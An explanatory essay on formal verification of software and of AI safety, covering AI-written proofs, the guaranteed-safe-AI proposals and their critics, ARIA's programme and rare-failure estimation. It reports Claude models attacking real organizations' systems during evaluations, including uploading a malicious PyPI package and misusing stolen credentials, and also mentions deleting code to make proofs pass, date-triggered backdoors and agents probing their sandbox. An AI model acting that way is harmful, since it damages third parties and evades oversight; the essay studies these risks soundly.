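The precondition is that *n* is not negative, and the postcondition is that *r* = *m* × *n*. Testing the program on 7 and 3 gives 21, but there are infinitely many other pairs. To cover them all, we need an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program checks whether to repeat the loop. Here we can use "*r* = *m* × *k*, and *k* is at most *n*".

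The invariant is true at the start, because *r* and *k* are both 0 and *n* is not negative. Each round adds *m* to *r* and 1 to *k*, so *r* = *m* × *k* stays true. A round begins only if *k* is less than *n*, so *k* can't go past *n*. When the loop ends, *k* is no longer less than *n*, so *k* = *n* and *r* = *m* × *n*. The loop does end, because *k* grows by 1 each round.

The proof needs the precondition because if *n* is −2, the loop never runs and the program returns 0, which is wrong unless *m* is 0. The proof also assumes that *r* can be as large as necessary. A computer that stores *r* in 32 bits cannot hold 100,000 × 100,000, so a proof about such a computer would need another precondition to limit *m* and *n*.

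Once someone has found the invariant, the remaining steps here are routine. In real programs, with nested loops and data spread across memory, finding the invariants can be the hardest part.

### What proofs cost when people wrote them

The operating-system core seL4 is the best-known example of verified software. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), it has 8,700 lines of C code and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Pre-QED* that seL4 took roughly two person-years to build and twenty to verify. At that rate, verifying a program with a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

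CompCert, from 2005, is a verified compiler. It translates C programs into the machine code that a processor runs, and it comes with a proof that the translation preserves each program's behaviour. Without such a proof, the compiler could introduce a mistake into the machine code even if engineers had verified the C program. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that CompCert's proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes CompCert as many person-years of work.

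### How AI changed the cost

Kleppmann (December 2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof they make up.

Test results at the time were mixed. The vericoding benchmark contains 12,504 formal specifications, and the AI model has to produce a program together with a proof that it meets the specification. The newsletter *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* gave these results for three languages:

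| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The models were tested on different problems in each language, so the rates are only roughly comparable. One likely reason for the gap is that Dafny uses an automatic solver for much of the proof, so the user mainly supplies conditions such as invariants. But users then have to trust that solver, whereas Lean checks every proof with a small kernel. On the narrower task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% within a year.

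Klaus and colleagues tried AI provers on code that companies use. They translated cryptographic programs from the language Rust into Lean and worked on eight targets. The programs belong to systems that issue short proofs that a computation ran correctly, so one bug can invalidate every proof a system issues. One function returns the smallest of up to three limits. In February 2026, the AI prover Aleph proved two theorems about it, one showing that the result never exceeds the first limit and one showing that it never exceeds another. By May, four other theorems about the function were still unproved. People had to write the specifications and find the loop invariants.

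Other work from the same month went further. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reported that a general-purpose AI system had translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean and proved the new version, lean-zip, correct. The main theorem is that compressing any data of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but lean-zip had passed the test suite too, which makes it very unlikely that it does this.

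De Moura suggests that an easy way to get a complete specification is to write a simple, slow program, then ask an AI for a faster one and a proof that the two always give the same result. In one example, de Moura wrote three lines, and the AI wrote 70 lines containing the faster program and the proof. This works when someone can write the simple program, as with sorting a list or compressing a file.

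### Turning 239 tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest project so far, carried out with the verification company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The team reused tests already written by the libraries' developers, so nobody had to write specifications.

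These tests were for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see whether it crashes. Each test is a short program that passes the input to a library. Lim and colleagues explain how the team turned 239 of these tests into theorems. The team compiled each test and its library into a single program, adding checks that crash it as soon as it uses memory it shouldn't. The theorem is that this program never crashes on any input, which rules out memory errors that attackers could exploit. Claude then wrote a proof in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq.

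A typical proof has about 600,000 lines. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a news report in Russian, says that one such proof covers a program of about 18,000 machine instructions, which is more than 30 lines of proof per instruction.

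When Claude found a real bug, it repaired the library and proved the theorem for the repaired version. It could have cheated by deleting code that might crash, so the team penalized changes to the code and audited them. Claude found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. Proofs about loops of unpredictable length need invariants, so Claude must also have found many invariants, a few months after Klaus and colleagues had to find their own by hand.

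The theorems cover only inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, although the team could raise this limit and repeat the proofs. They also rely on mathematical models of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, while most servers use other types of processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, which is much more common than RISC-V but harder to model.

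The model of Linux also allows only one thread at a time. The software that runs a large language model usually has many threads and does most of its arithmetic on GPUs, so this method does not yet cover it. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) deals with processors that share memory. Its team used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching, down to the bytes of its machine code. But the team had to plan the proof in detail, and their instructions to the AI were about three times as long as the paper.

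### What "never crashes" leaves out

Each test uses its library in one way, and the theorem covers only that use. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that lets a program read data in portions. The library should limit each request to the number of bytes that remain, but it mistakenly limits it to the total size of the data.

Suppose the data is 64 bytes long and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. The second read starts after byte 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end, into memory that may contain secrets. The test reads only once, from the beginning, so the mistake doesn't affect it. The theorem that this test never crashes is therefore true, even though the library has a security flaw.

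Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of test, which reads its input as a list of instructions and can make any sequence of calls that the library's rules permit. A proof about such a test would cover every program that follows those rules. They have built tests of this kind for 29 libraries and published them as a challenge, because the proofs are harder. Each proof must account for arbitrarily long sequences of calls and all the state the library keeps between them.

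Many flaws never cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. For example, a server could run smoothly while letting every employee download a model's weights when only three people should be able to.

Ruling out logic bugs requires a written set of rules for what the software should do. For some software, a published standard already contains those rules. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the standard for its data format. A company's own software for running AI agents will rarely have such a standard.

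An AI can also choose what to formalize. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had the model Opus 5.5 formalize the code of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome this as a way of finding bugs but point out that it doesn't establish whether the code is correct, because the AI also wrote the formal model and the specification. De Moura expects AI to draft specifications but thinks people will still have to read each one and confirm that it matches what they meant.

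### Bugs outside the proof

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but doesn't take the label "formally verified" as a sign that a system has no bugs. An experiment with lean-zip, which the programmer kirancodes describes in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, supports both attitudes. The first step was to remove all theorems and documentation, so that nothing revealed that the code was verified. Claude then attacked the remaining code. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the software more than 105 million times. They found no memory errors in the verified code and two bugs outside it.

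One bug was in the unverified code that reads ZIP archives. A 156-byte file can list the size of its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program crashes when it tries to reserve that much memory.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs rely on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. But a 64-bit number starts again from 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes reserves only 23. The program then reads data into this space as if it were the size requested, and may overwrite the memory after it. The theorem about compression was still true, but it did not cover the runtime's C++ code. Every version of Lean up to then had this bug, so other verified Lean programs were exposed to it too.

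CompCert has a similar record. Kirancodes cites a 2011 study that tested compilers with randomly generated programs. The study found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimization steps but found some in the unverified part that first processes the C code. Both cases suggest that verification works well where people apply it, and that attackers will do better to target unverified code.

The models behind a proof can also be wrong. While verifying xv6, the team found 11 bugs in the operating system and one in the formal model they relied on to describe the RISC-V processor. De Moura mentions an inconsistency that two verification tools had failed to detect in an earlier verification of Rabia, a method by which several computers agree on a result.

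Testing is therefore still useful after a proof. *Keel* (2026) presents a verified checker for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, each of which must carry a proof, as in Necula's proof-carrying code. Its developers ran the checker on about 64 million altered certificates without a crash. They note that this fuzzing tests the proof's assumptions, such as whether the compiled code behaves like its mathematical model, but adds nothing to the proof itself.

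Some attacks need no bug in the usual sense. If a program compares a password letter by letter and stops at the first mistake, it takes slightly longer when the first letters are right. An attacker who measures the time can then guess the password one letter at a time. Timing is a side channel, an unintended route by which information leaks. Power use and radio emissions can leak information too. *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* calls this problem the "world-spec gap". Engineers can include side channels in a specification, but only the ones they think of.

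### Which AI risks do these proofs reduce?

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Attackers often break into servers through memory errors, and proofs like those for the 123 libraries can exclude these errors from the code they cover. Engineers can also prove limits on how much data leaves a data centre. Suppose the weights take up a terabyte and all outgoing traffic passes through a gateway with a verified limit of 10 gigabytes a day. Copying the weights out would then take 100 days, which gives staff time to notice.

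That limit would apply to both a hacker and a model trying to copy itself elsewhere, but it would not stop an employee who walks out with a disk. Verified login software would not stop someone with a stolen password either, because that person would meet Tegmark and Omohundro's requirement of valid credentials.

Verified software can also help confine an agent to its sandbox. This matters more as models get better at finding bugs, because a model could search the software that confines it for flaws, the way Claude searched the code around lean-zip. Developers can reduce this risk by making the barrier small enough to verify completely, as with seL4.

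Faults in the infrastructure are often easy to specify, too. For example, it would be useful to prove that no user ever receives a reply meant for someone else, or that the agent's software sends no further commands after an operator presses "stop". Neither proof would require understanding the model's weights.

But these proofs don't limit what a model does through the channels it is allowed to use. Suppose a clinic lets an agent read patients' files and send email so that it can answer patients' questions. The agent might send one patient's records to another, or talk a patient out of a treatment they need, even if the file server and the mail program both work exactly as specified.

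Engineers could prevent the first of these with a verified rule that the agent can open only one patient's file per session and email only that patient. This rule concerns file names and addresses, so they can state it exactly, but they have no exact definition of harmful advice.

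## Can the safety of an advanced AI be stated as a theorem?

To prove that an AI agent's emails to a clinic's patients are harmless, engineers would need an exact definition of harm and an exact description of the patients and medicines involved. Two groups of researchers have proposed proving safety this way for AI systems in general, including systems more intelligent than people.

### Two proposals

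Tegmark and Omohundro divide programming into four steps: discovering the algorithms and knowledge a program needs, specifying what it may do, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They want people to control the specification, with AI helping them notice omissions, and AI to do most of the other work. Neural networks would discover the algorithms and knowledge, because they learn so well. Other tools would then turn what the networks had learned into ordinary code, which is easier to verify.

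The plan also covers physical machines. A "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks for a proof or a digital signature before it allows an action, such as a drone taking off. Tegmark and Omohundro consider a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make its DNA, and spreads the virus with drones. Under their plan, the design software, the chips it runs on, the DNA synthesis machine, and the drones would each work only with a proof of safety, so there would be several places to stop the attack.

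Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, describe a wider family of approaches called "guaranteed safe AI". The AI system can remain a neural network that nobody understands, as long as a verifier approves what it does. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm never happens. They grade the three components (the world model, the safety specification and the verifier) by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table shows some of the levels.

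| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | No model, only assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | No model, because the property must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0 to 7) | No specification | 4: a logical formula that relies on neural networks to recognize some human concepts | Everything people might want, in all contexts |
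| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | 6: testing that would eventually cover every input if it ran forever | A sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The highest level for world models suits properties that don't depend on the world at all, such as a 500-word limit on a chatbot's replies. One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser model of the people around it. Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. At level 8, developers can stop testing at any time and know how much they have not yet covered.

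### The form of the theorem

Both proposals lead to theorems of the same form:

*If the world behaves as M describes, then S satisfies P.*

S is the system, M is the world model and P is the property people want. Suppose S is the braking software of a self-driving car, and P is that the car never hits a pedestrian while it is moving. M's two main assumptions are that the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second and that no pedestrian moves faster than 3 metres per second. For simplicity, the car drives straight ahead, detects everyone nearby and reacts at once.

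At 10 metres per second, the car needs 2 seconds and 10 metres to stop. A pedestrian can cover at most 6 metres in that time. So if the car starts braking as soon as anyone comes within 6 metres of the 10-metre stretch ahead, it will stop before anyone can step in front of it.

The proof covers every pedestrian, including those who suddenly change direction, and it needs no theory of what they are thinking. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for anything as complex as a human being. M allows a whole set of behaviours instead of predicting one, and the verifier has to prove P for all of them.

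The conclusion no longer follows if the road is icy or someone rides an electric scooter at 7 metres per second. Engineers could raise the assumed limit to 12 metres per second, but then the car would have to brake for anyone within 24 metres and might hardly move in a city. An M that allows for more possibilities makes the theorem apply more often, but it can make the system less useful.

Computation helps with every part of the theorem, though not equally:

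| Part | What computation can do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| S, the system | Write the code and compare the running copy with the one in the proof | Whether the hardware works as intended |
| M, the world model | Fit models to data and work out what they predict | Whether the data and the models considered are good enough |
| P, the property | Draft definitions and find cases where two drafts disagree | Which draft people actually want |
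| "If ... then" | Find a proof and check it | Only the correctness of the checker and the rules it uses |
| "The world behaves as M describes" | Compare predictions with measurements | Whether the match will continue in new situations |

### Writing down harm

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a possible definition of harm, based on a mathematical model of causes and effects. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1 that measures how good it is, and the situation has a default utility that represents what people would normally expect. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome with utility below the default and an alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

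Suppose a chatbot tells a patient to stop taking a medicine, and the patient ends up with a utility of 0.3. The advice caused harm if the default utility is 0.7 and correct advice would have led to 0.8, but not if the patient would have ended up at 0.3 whatever the chatbot wrote.

Whether an AI caused harm can depend on the choice of default. Suppose a chatbot declines to help with a job application, and the applicant misses out on a job they would have got with its help. The chatbot caused harm if the default is that people get help, but not if the default is that people write their own applications. We cannot calculate which default is right. Dalrymple and colleagues present the definition only as a starting point.

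Developers could instead use a simpler measure, such as the number of patients who complain. But a measure that works in ordinary conditions can fail once a capable system optimizes for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, the chatbot could lower that number by persuading patients not to complain.

Engineers can sometimes avoid defining a difficult concept by writing the specification for the whole system. For example, nobody has an exact definition of which camera images show a pedestrian, but engineers building a self-driving car can define a collision. This works because the damage is physical and easy to recognize. It helps less with a chatbot, whose replies may cause harm weeks later through someone else's decision.

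### A machine that must never make a dangerous pathogen

Both proposals use DNA synthesis machines as an example. These machines build DNA from a sequence of letters that a user enters, so someone could try to use one to make a virus. The requirement that a machine "never makes a dangerous pathogen" is not yet exact, and there are several ways to make it exact.

| P | What M must contain | What remains unproved |
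|---|---|---|
| The machine never makes a sequence on a fixed list of pathogens | How the machine turns an order into DNA, and what happens if someone tampers with it | That the list includes every dangerous sequence |
| The machine makes only sequences that an authority has digitally signed | The same, and the assumption that nobody can forge a signature or steal the signing key | That the authority judged each sequence correctly |
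| The machine makes only sequences whose risk of harm is below a set limit | How DNA sequences cause disease in people | That the biology in M is correct |

The version that uses a list is the easiest to prove. Software can compare each order with the list exactly, and engineers can prove that no listed sequence reaches the part of the machine that makes DNA. But the people who write the list also have to decide how closely a sequence can resemble a listed pathogen before it is blocked. A loose limit may let something dangerous through, while a strict one will block harmless research. The theorem also covers only one machine, not what a laboratory could do with DNA from several.

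Omohundro has suggested digital signatures, which remove the biology from M and leave the decision to a committee. The theorem is then about access control, like a theorem about verified login software. It would still be valuable because an AI system couldn't get around the committee by finding a bug in the machine's software. But the theorem would remain true even if the committee approved a dangerous sequence by mistake and the machine made it.

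The risk limit comes closest to what people want. Dalrymple and colleagues use it in their main example, where an AI system has to verify that each sequence's risk stays below a conservative limit. The risk limit also needs by far the most ambitious M, because the same sequence can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

### Is the world too complicated to model?

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a detailed critique of both proposals, to which Omohundro and others replied. Dickson's basic objection is that proofs are about symbols, while harm happens in the physical world. For NASA's Perseverance mission, engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but they didn't prove that the spacecraft would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk.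 On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

Omohundro replied that engineers already use precise models to build bridges that stand for generations, and that proof assistants could check whether a new design follows the same rules. Another critic answered that these rules work for designers who want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still make it fall. This is a serious problem for Omohundro's reply, because he and Tegmark want protection against AI systems that look for such gaps.

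*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a related warning from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a safety proof based on current physics could become irrelevant when physics is next revised. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that today's best theories appear to be completely accurate in some domains, and that P can require the system to stay within them. This answer is convincing on that point, but for a DNA machine, getting from known physics to a usable model of a human body is a much bigger problem than undiscovered physics.

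Dalrymple and colleagues also expect M to be imperfect and show how to allow for this. If M is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for *n* steps will hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)*ⁿ*. If each step lasts an hour and ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee is about 99.8% for a day but only about 42% for a year. This is one reason to approve a system for a short period and verify it again before extending its use.

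But ε has to come from evidence about the world. If an AI system searches for situations where M is wrong, those situations will come up more often than past experience suggests. Dickson adds that a probability is not much comfort when one failure could be catastrophic. Few people would accept a DNA machine with a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen.

Dalrymple and colleagues defend world models by pointing out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that the world model M at least makes them explicit, so outsiders can examine and challenge them. They also argue that if AI systems become able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the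 system might try.

Dickson also objects that the most worrying threats are too complex to model. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect someone, researchers might have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

Defenders replied that nobody had proposed such a simulation, since a list of forbidden sequences or a signature requirement would be enough. Omohundro also pointed out that people can prove things about the future without simulating it. For example, if someone pulls a weight on an ideal, frictionless spring 10 centimetres from its resting position and lets go, the weight will never move further than 10 centimetres from that position. Moving further would take more energy than the spring held at the start, and the total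 energy never changes. This proves a limit for all future time without calculating where the weight will be at any moment.

These replies work for narrow properties, but nobody knows of a quantity like energy that limits what a virus can do to an immune system or what a conversation can do to a person's beliefs. Dickson's example of misinformation is especially hard to answer because a chatbot's developer can't know where people will repeat what the chatbot says, and even a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

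M can become too large even when it contains only software. One critic imagined a program that sends a series of ordinary requests to someone else's database and accidentally triggers a bug. To prove that an agent never breaks another system, engineers would have to model every system it might contact, including bugs nobody has found.

Dickson also doubts that anyone could collect enough data about the starting state of the world. Researchers at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain. The self-driving car example suggests a way to do without such data, because its M allows for every state of mind a pedestrian could be in. This works only because a single number, the pedestrian's top speed, is enough to prove P. Nobody has found a similar number for how patients respond to medical advice.

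Finally, a valid proof may not describe the machine actually in use, which may contain a faulty chip or a secret backdoor. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware with sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys. If a machine could still sign messages with its keys, users would have good reason to believe that nobody had tampered with it.

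Those sensors need a separate theorem, with an M that describes the hardware correctly. The Rowhammer attack shows why this is difficult. A program can change the data in some memory cells by repeatedly reading neighbouring ones, even if its programming language doesn't let it access the cells it changes. A proof that assumes perfect memory would miss this. Still, a sealed device is much easier to model than a human body, so Dickson's objection seems easier to overcome here than for biology. Dickson expects such guarantees to require continuous physical inspection, and the replies don't completely remove that need.

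### What do the AI proofs of 2026 settle?

Tegmark and Omohundro anticipated the objection that nobody could prove anything about such complex systems. They replied that a powerful AI would find the proofs, and that people would only need to understand the specification and the proof checker, which could be a few hundred lines long. In 2023 they acknowledged that AI was not yet good enough to do this. Dickson agreed that AI would help find proofs but saw little evidence that it would help much with models and specifications. Dickson expected that AI would provide major help against serious threats only once it was superintelligent, if ever, and that this would be too late.

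Tegmark and Omohundro were right about finding proofs. By the end of 2026, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and had written 180 million lines of proofs about widely used software. The software proofs also count against Dickson's timing, because they rule out memory errors that attackers exploit and did not require superintelligence.

The results also support the idea that people can use proofs from an AI system they don't trust. Dalrymple and colleagues had also suggested training a prover only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would know little about the outside world. The systems that succeeded in 2026 included general-purpose models such as Claude, which were trained without that precaution.

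But none of these proofs needed a new model of biology or human behaviour. The Riemann hypothesis needs no M, because it is about numbers. The software proofs needed models of Linux and a processor, which follow rules that engineers wrote down. The results therefore do little to test Dickson's main point, that modelling and specification are the harder problems.

Better provers can still help with M and P indirectly. Suppose an engineer's traffic model requires every car to stay 50 metres from every other car. An AI system might quickly prove that no car in the model can park beside another, and the engineer would notice the mistake. This only works when a wrong assumption has consequences that look absurd, and for Wi-Fi they looked reasonable.

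### The proof that missed the KRACK attack

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network protected by the WPA2 security standard, the phone and the router exchange four messages, called the four-way handshake, to agree on a new secret key. Vanhoef (2017) notes in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that researchers had proved that the key stays secret and, separately, that the encryption is secure. Apart from password guessing, nobody had found an attack on the handshake in over a decade.

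In October 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published an attack on WPA2, which they called KRACK. It relies on how WPA2 uses the key. The phone uses the key and a counter to calculate a stream of random-looking bits, which it combines with the message. The counter must never repeat while the key stays the same, or two messages will use the same stream.

If the router gets no reply to its third message, it sends the message again. A phone that received it twice would install the same key a second time and reset the counter. An attacker could cause this by blocking the phone's reply.

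A small example shows why repeating a stream is dangerous. To encrypt a message, the phone compares each bit with the matching bit of the stream and writes 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. With the stream 1100, the message 0110 becomes 1010, and the message 1010 becomes 0110. If an attacker compares the two encrypted messages in the same way, the stream cancels out and the result is 1100, the same as comparing the two original messages. An attacker who can guess one message can then work out the other.

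The KRACK attacker never learns the key, so the theorem that the key stays secret is still true. But *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, published by Galois, a company that specializes in formal methods, describes the result as a total loss of the privacy the protocol attempts to guarantee.

*Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) examines how the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi was possible despite a formal security proof. Researchers had proved properties of the handshake and the encryption separately, but the flaw lay in how the two worked together. Proving that the key stayed secret did not guarantee that messages stayed private, because the encryption was secure only if its counter never repeated. More computing power would have confirmed the same theorems without exposing the flaw.

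Computation can help once someone asks the wider question. *Countering the Kracks Caused by Cracking the Counters*, a later formal analysis of WPA2, accounts for the repeated messages that KRACK exploits. A proof about the whole protocol is longer than one about the handshake alone. If proofs take less work, engineers can more easily verify a complete system instead of its separate parts, but they still have to decide what the system includes.

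### The test network that was connected to the internet

A false M can be as dangerous as a weak P. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported in July that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during tests. A fuller account in September added a fourth incident. In each test, the model had to break into a practice machine and find hidden information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left the connection open.

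No formal proof was involved, but it is easy to write one that would have applied. If a network has no connection to the outside, then nothing a model does inside it can reach an outside computer, however capable or hostile the model is. This would have remained true throughout the incidents, but it would have protected nobody, because the premise that the network had no outside connection was false.

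The model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic reports that the model kept describing its environment as a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was real. When researchers replayed parts of the test with clearer evidence, the model's actions changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

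The same mistaken assumption can also defeat a safeguard meant to catch the problem. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

The specification was incomplete too. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. None of the instructions stated which systems the model was allowed to attack, so even a perfect guarantee that it would attack only permitted systems would have had no clear meaning.

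Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking M while a system is running and switching to a safe backup if M turns out to be wrong. Here, a small program that regularly tried to open a public web page from inside the test network could have revealed the open connection. Engineers could also prove that the network's settings allow no connection to the outside, instead of assuming it, but they would still have to trust that the settings describe every cable and wireless link. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, but it also wants its models to behave well when such barriers fail.

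### Learning the world model from data

When a situation is too complex for people to model by hand, AI could learn M from data. Many learning methods give wrong answers with high confidence in new situations, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest keeping many theories and giving each a probability. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's coauthors, has developed this approach further.

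Suppose a clinic's AI system may recommend a new drug only if the risk of a serious side effect is below 5%. The system starts with two theories, that the drug harms 1% of patients and that it harms 10%, and gives each a probability of 50%. Then 20 patients take the drug and none has the side effect. This result has a probability of about 82% under the first theory and 12% under the second, so the probability of the second theory falls to about 13%.

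The system could now average the two theories, which gives a risk of about 2.2%, and recommend the drug. A more cautious system would use the worst plausible theory, where plausible might mean a probability of at least 1%. It would calculate a risk of 10% and wait. After 50 patients without a side effect, the probability of the second theory falls to about 0.8%, so the cautious system would recommend the drug too. Bengio and several co-authors have studied this kind of limit, in which a system rejects an action if a plausible theory predicts too much harm.

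Anyone can do the calculation by hand for two theories, but an exact calculation is usually impossible in practice for a vast number of them. Researchers instead estimate the probabilities by training neural networks or drawing many random samples. More computation can bring these estimates closer to the exact values.

But even the exact values only divide the probability among the theories under consideration. Suppose the drug is dangerous only in combination with another medicine, which none of the 50 patients took. If no theory includes this possibility, the system will assign a higher and higher probability to the drug being safe. To find the problem, someone has to think of the combination or observe patients who take both medicines. AI systems may become good at proposing such theories, but no proof about the existing theories would show that a theory was missing.

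### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had a budget of £59 million. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal.

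One part, Technical Area 1, was to develop a common language and platform for writing world models and specifications and checking certificates. ARIA funded mathematicians and computer scientists to work on the theory behind it, including ways to reason about programs that involve probability. Six other teams, from fields such as economics, law and philosophy, studied how specifications could reflect what society values.

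Technical Area 2 was about machine learning. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a June 2025 call for a single team to lead the area's second phase, with a budget of £18 million. ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed, and explained in November that the programme would probably have chosen no team (ARIA, 2025). The last four or five leading AI models had improved so quickly that the programme expected many of the capabilities it needed to arrive soon without its help.

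In 2026 the programme expanded Technical Area 1 instead, and Nora Ammann became its director. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the original plan aimed to show that advanced AI could have a real economic impact in business and safety-critical fields. ARIA said the next phase would focus more on applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. It also planned to develop the programme's tools into open infrastructure for others to use, so the tools were not yet finished.

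ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use. Their goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA reviews further applications every quarter but expects to fund only a few.

The programme's decision to stop its machine-learning call supports Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that AI would soon be able to supply the proofs. Its new focus also fits Dickson's view that formal verification works best on software and hardware. The change doesn't show that broader world models have failed, because ARIA attributed it to the speed of AI progress. But a proof about Android code mainly needs a model of a processor and an operating system, which engineers can test against real devices, and it doesn't need a definition of harm to a person.

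## Can arguments weaker than proof reduce the uncertainty?

Developers who can't prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice can still test it. If it fails on a share *p* of all inputs, it will pass *n* random, independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. For large *n*, this is about 5% when *p* = 3/*n*, and lower when *p* is higher. So after *n* tests without a failure, developers can have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

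A million tests without a failure therefore give an upper limit of three failures per million inputs. A chatbot that answers a billion messages a day could fail 3,000 times a day without exceeding this limit.

The million tests also provide almost no information about rarer failures. A system that fails on one input in 10¹⁰ and a system that fails on one in 10²⁰ will both pass all of them at least 99.99% of the time. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses this comparison to explain why random sampling can't measure very small probabilities.

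Very rare failures matter because they can become common when conditions change. Suppose a strange phrase makes a chatbot ignore its safety training, and the phrase appears in one ordinary message in a trillion. Once someone posts it online, thousands of people may use it on the same day. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, so it would pass any number of tests that look like 2025.

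Wu and Hilton suggest a way to look for such a model. Developers could define a very broad distribution of inputs that gives at least a tiny probability to every input the model might receive in use, including messages that appear to come from 2032. They would then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output on an input drawn from this distribution. That probability might be far too small to measure by sampling, so the estimate would have to use information about how the network works internally.

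### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

One way to use such knowledge is in a proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses it to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy over all its possible inputs. The verifiers in the annual competition mostly prove that a network's answer stays the same near one particular input.

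Researchers trained 151 very small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists, so a computer can prove a model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them. Accuracy averaged 99.92% across the 151 models. Each proof takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations, and each extra number in the list would multiply the number of possible lists by 64.

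To find shorter proofs, the team worked out how the models do the task. A model gives more attention to larger numbers, and each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. The number 50 therefore gets about 40 times as much attention as 47. The model then copies the number it attends to most.

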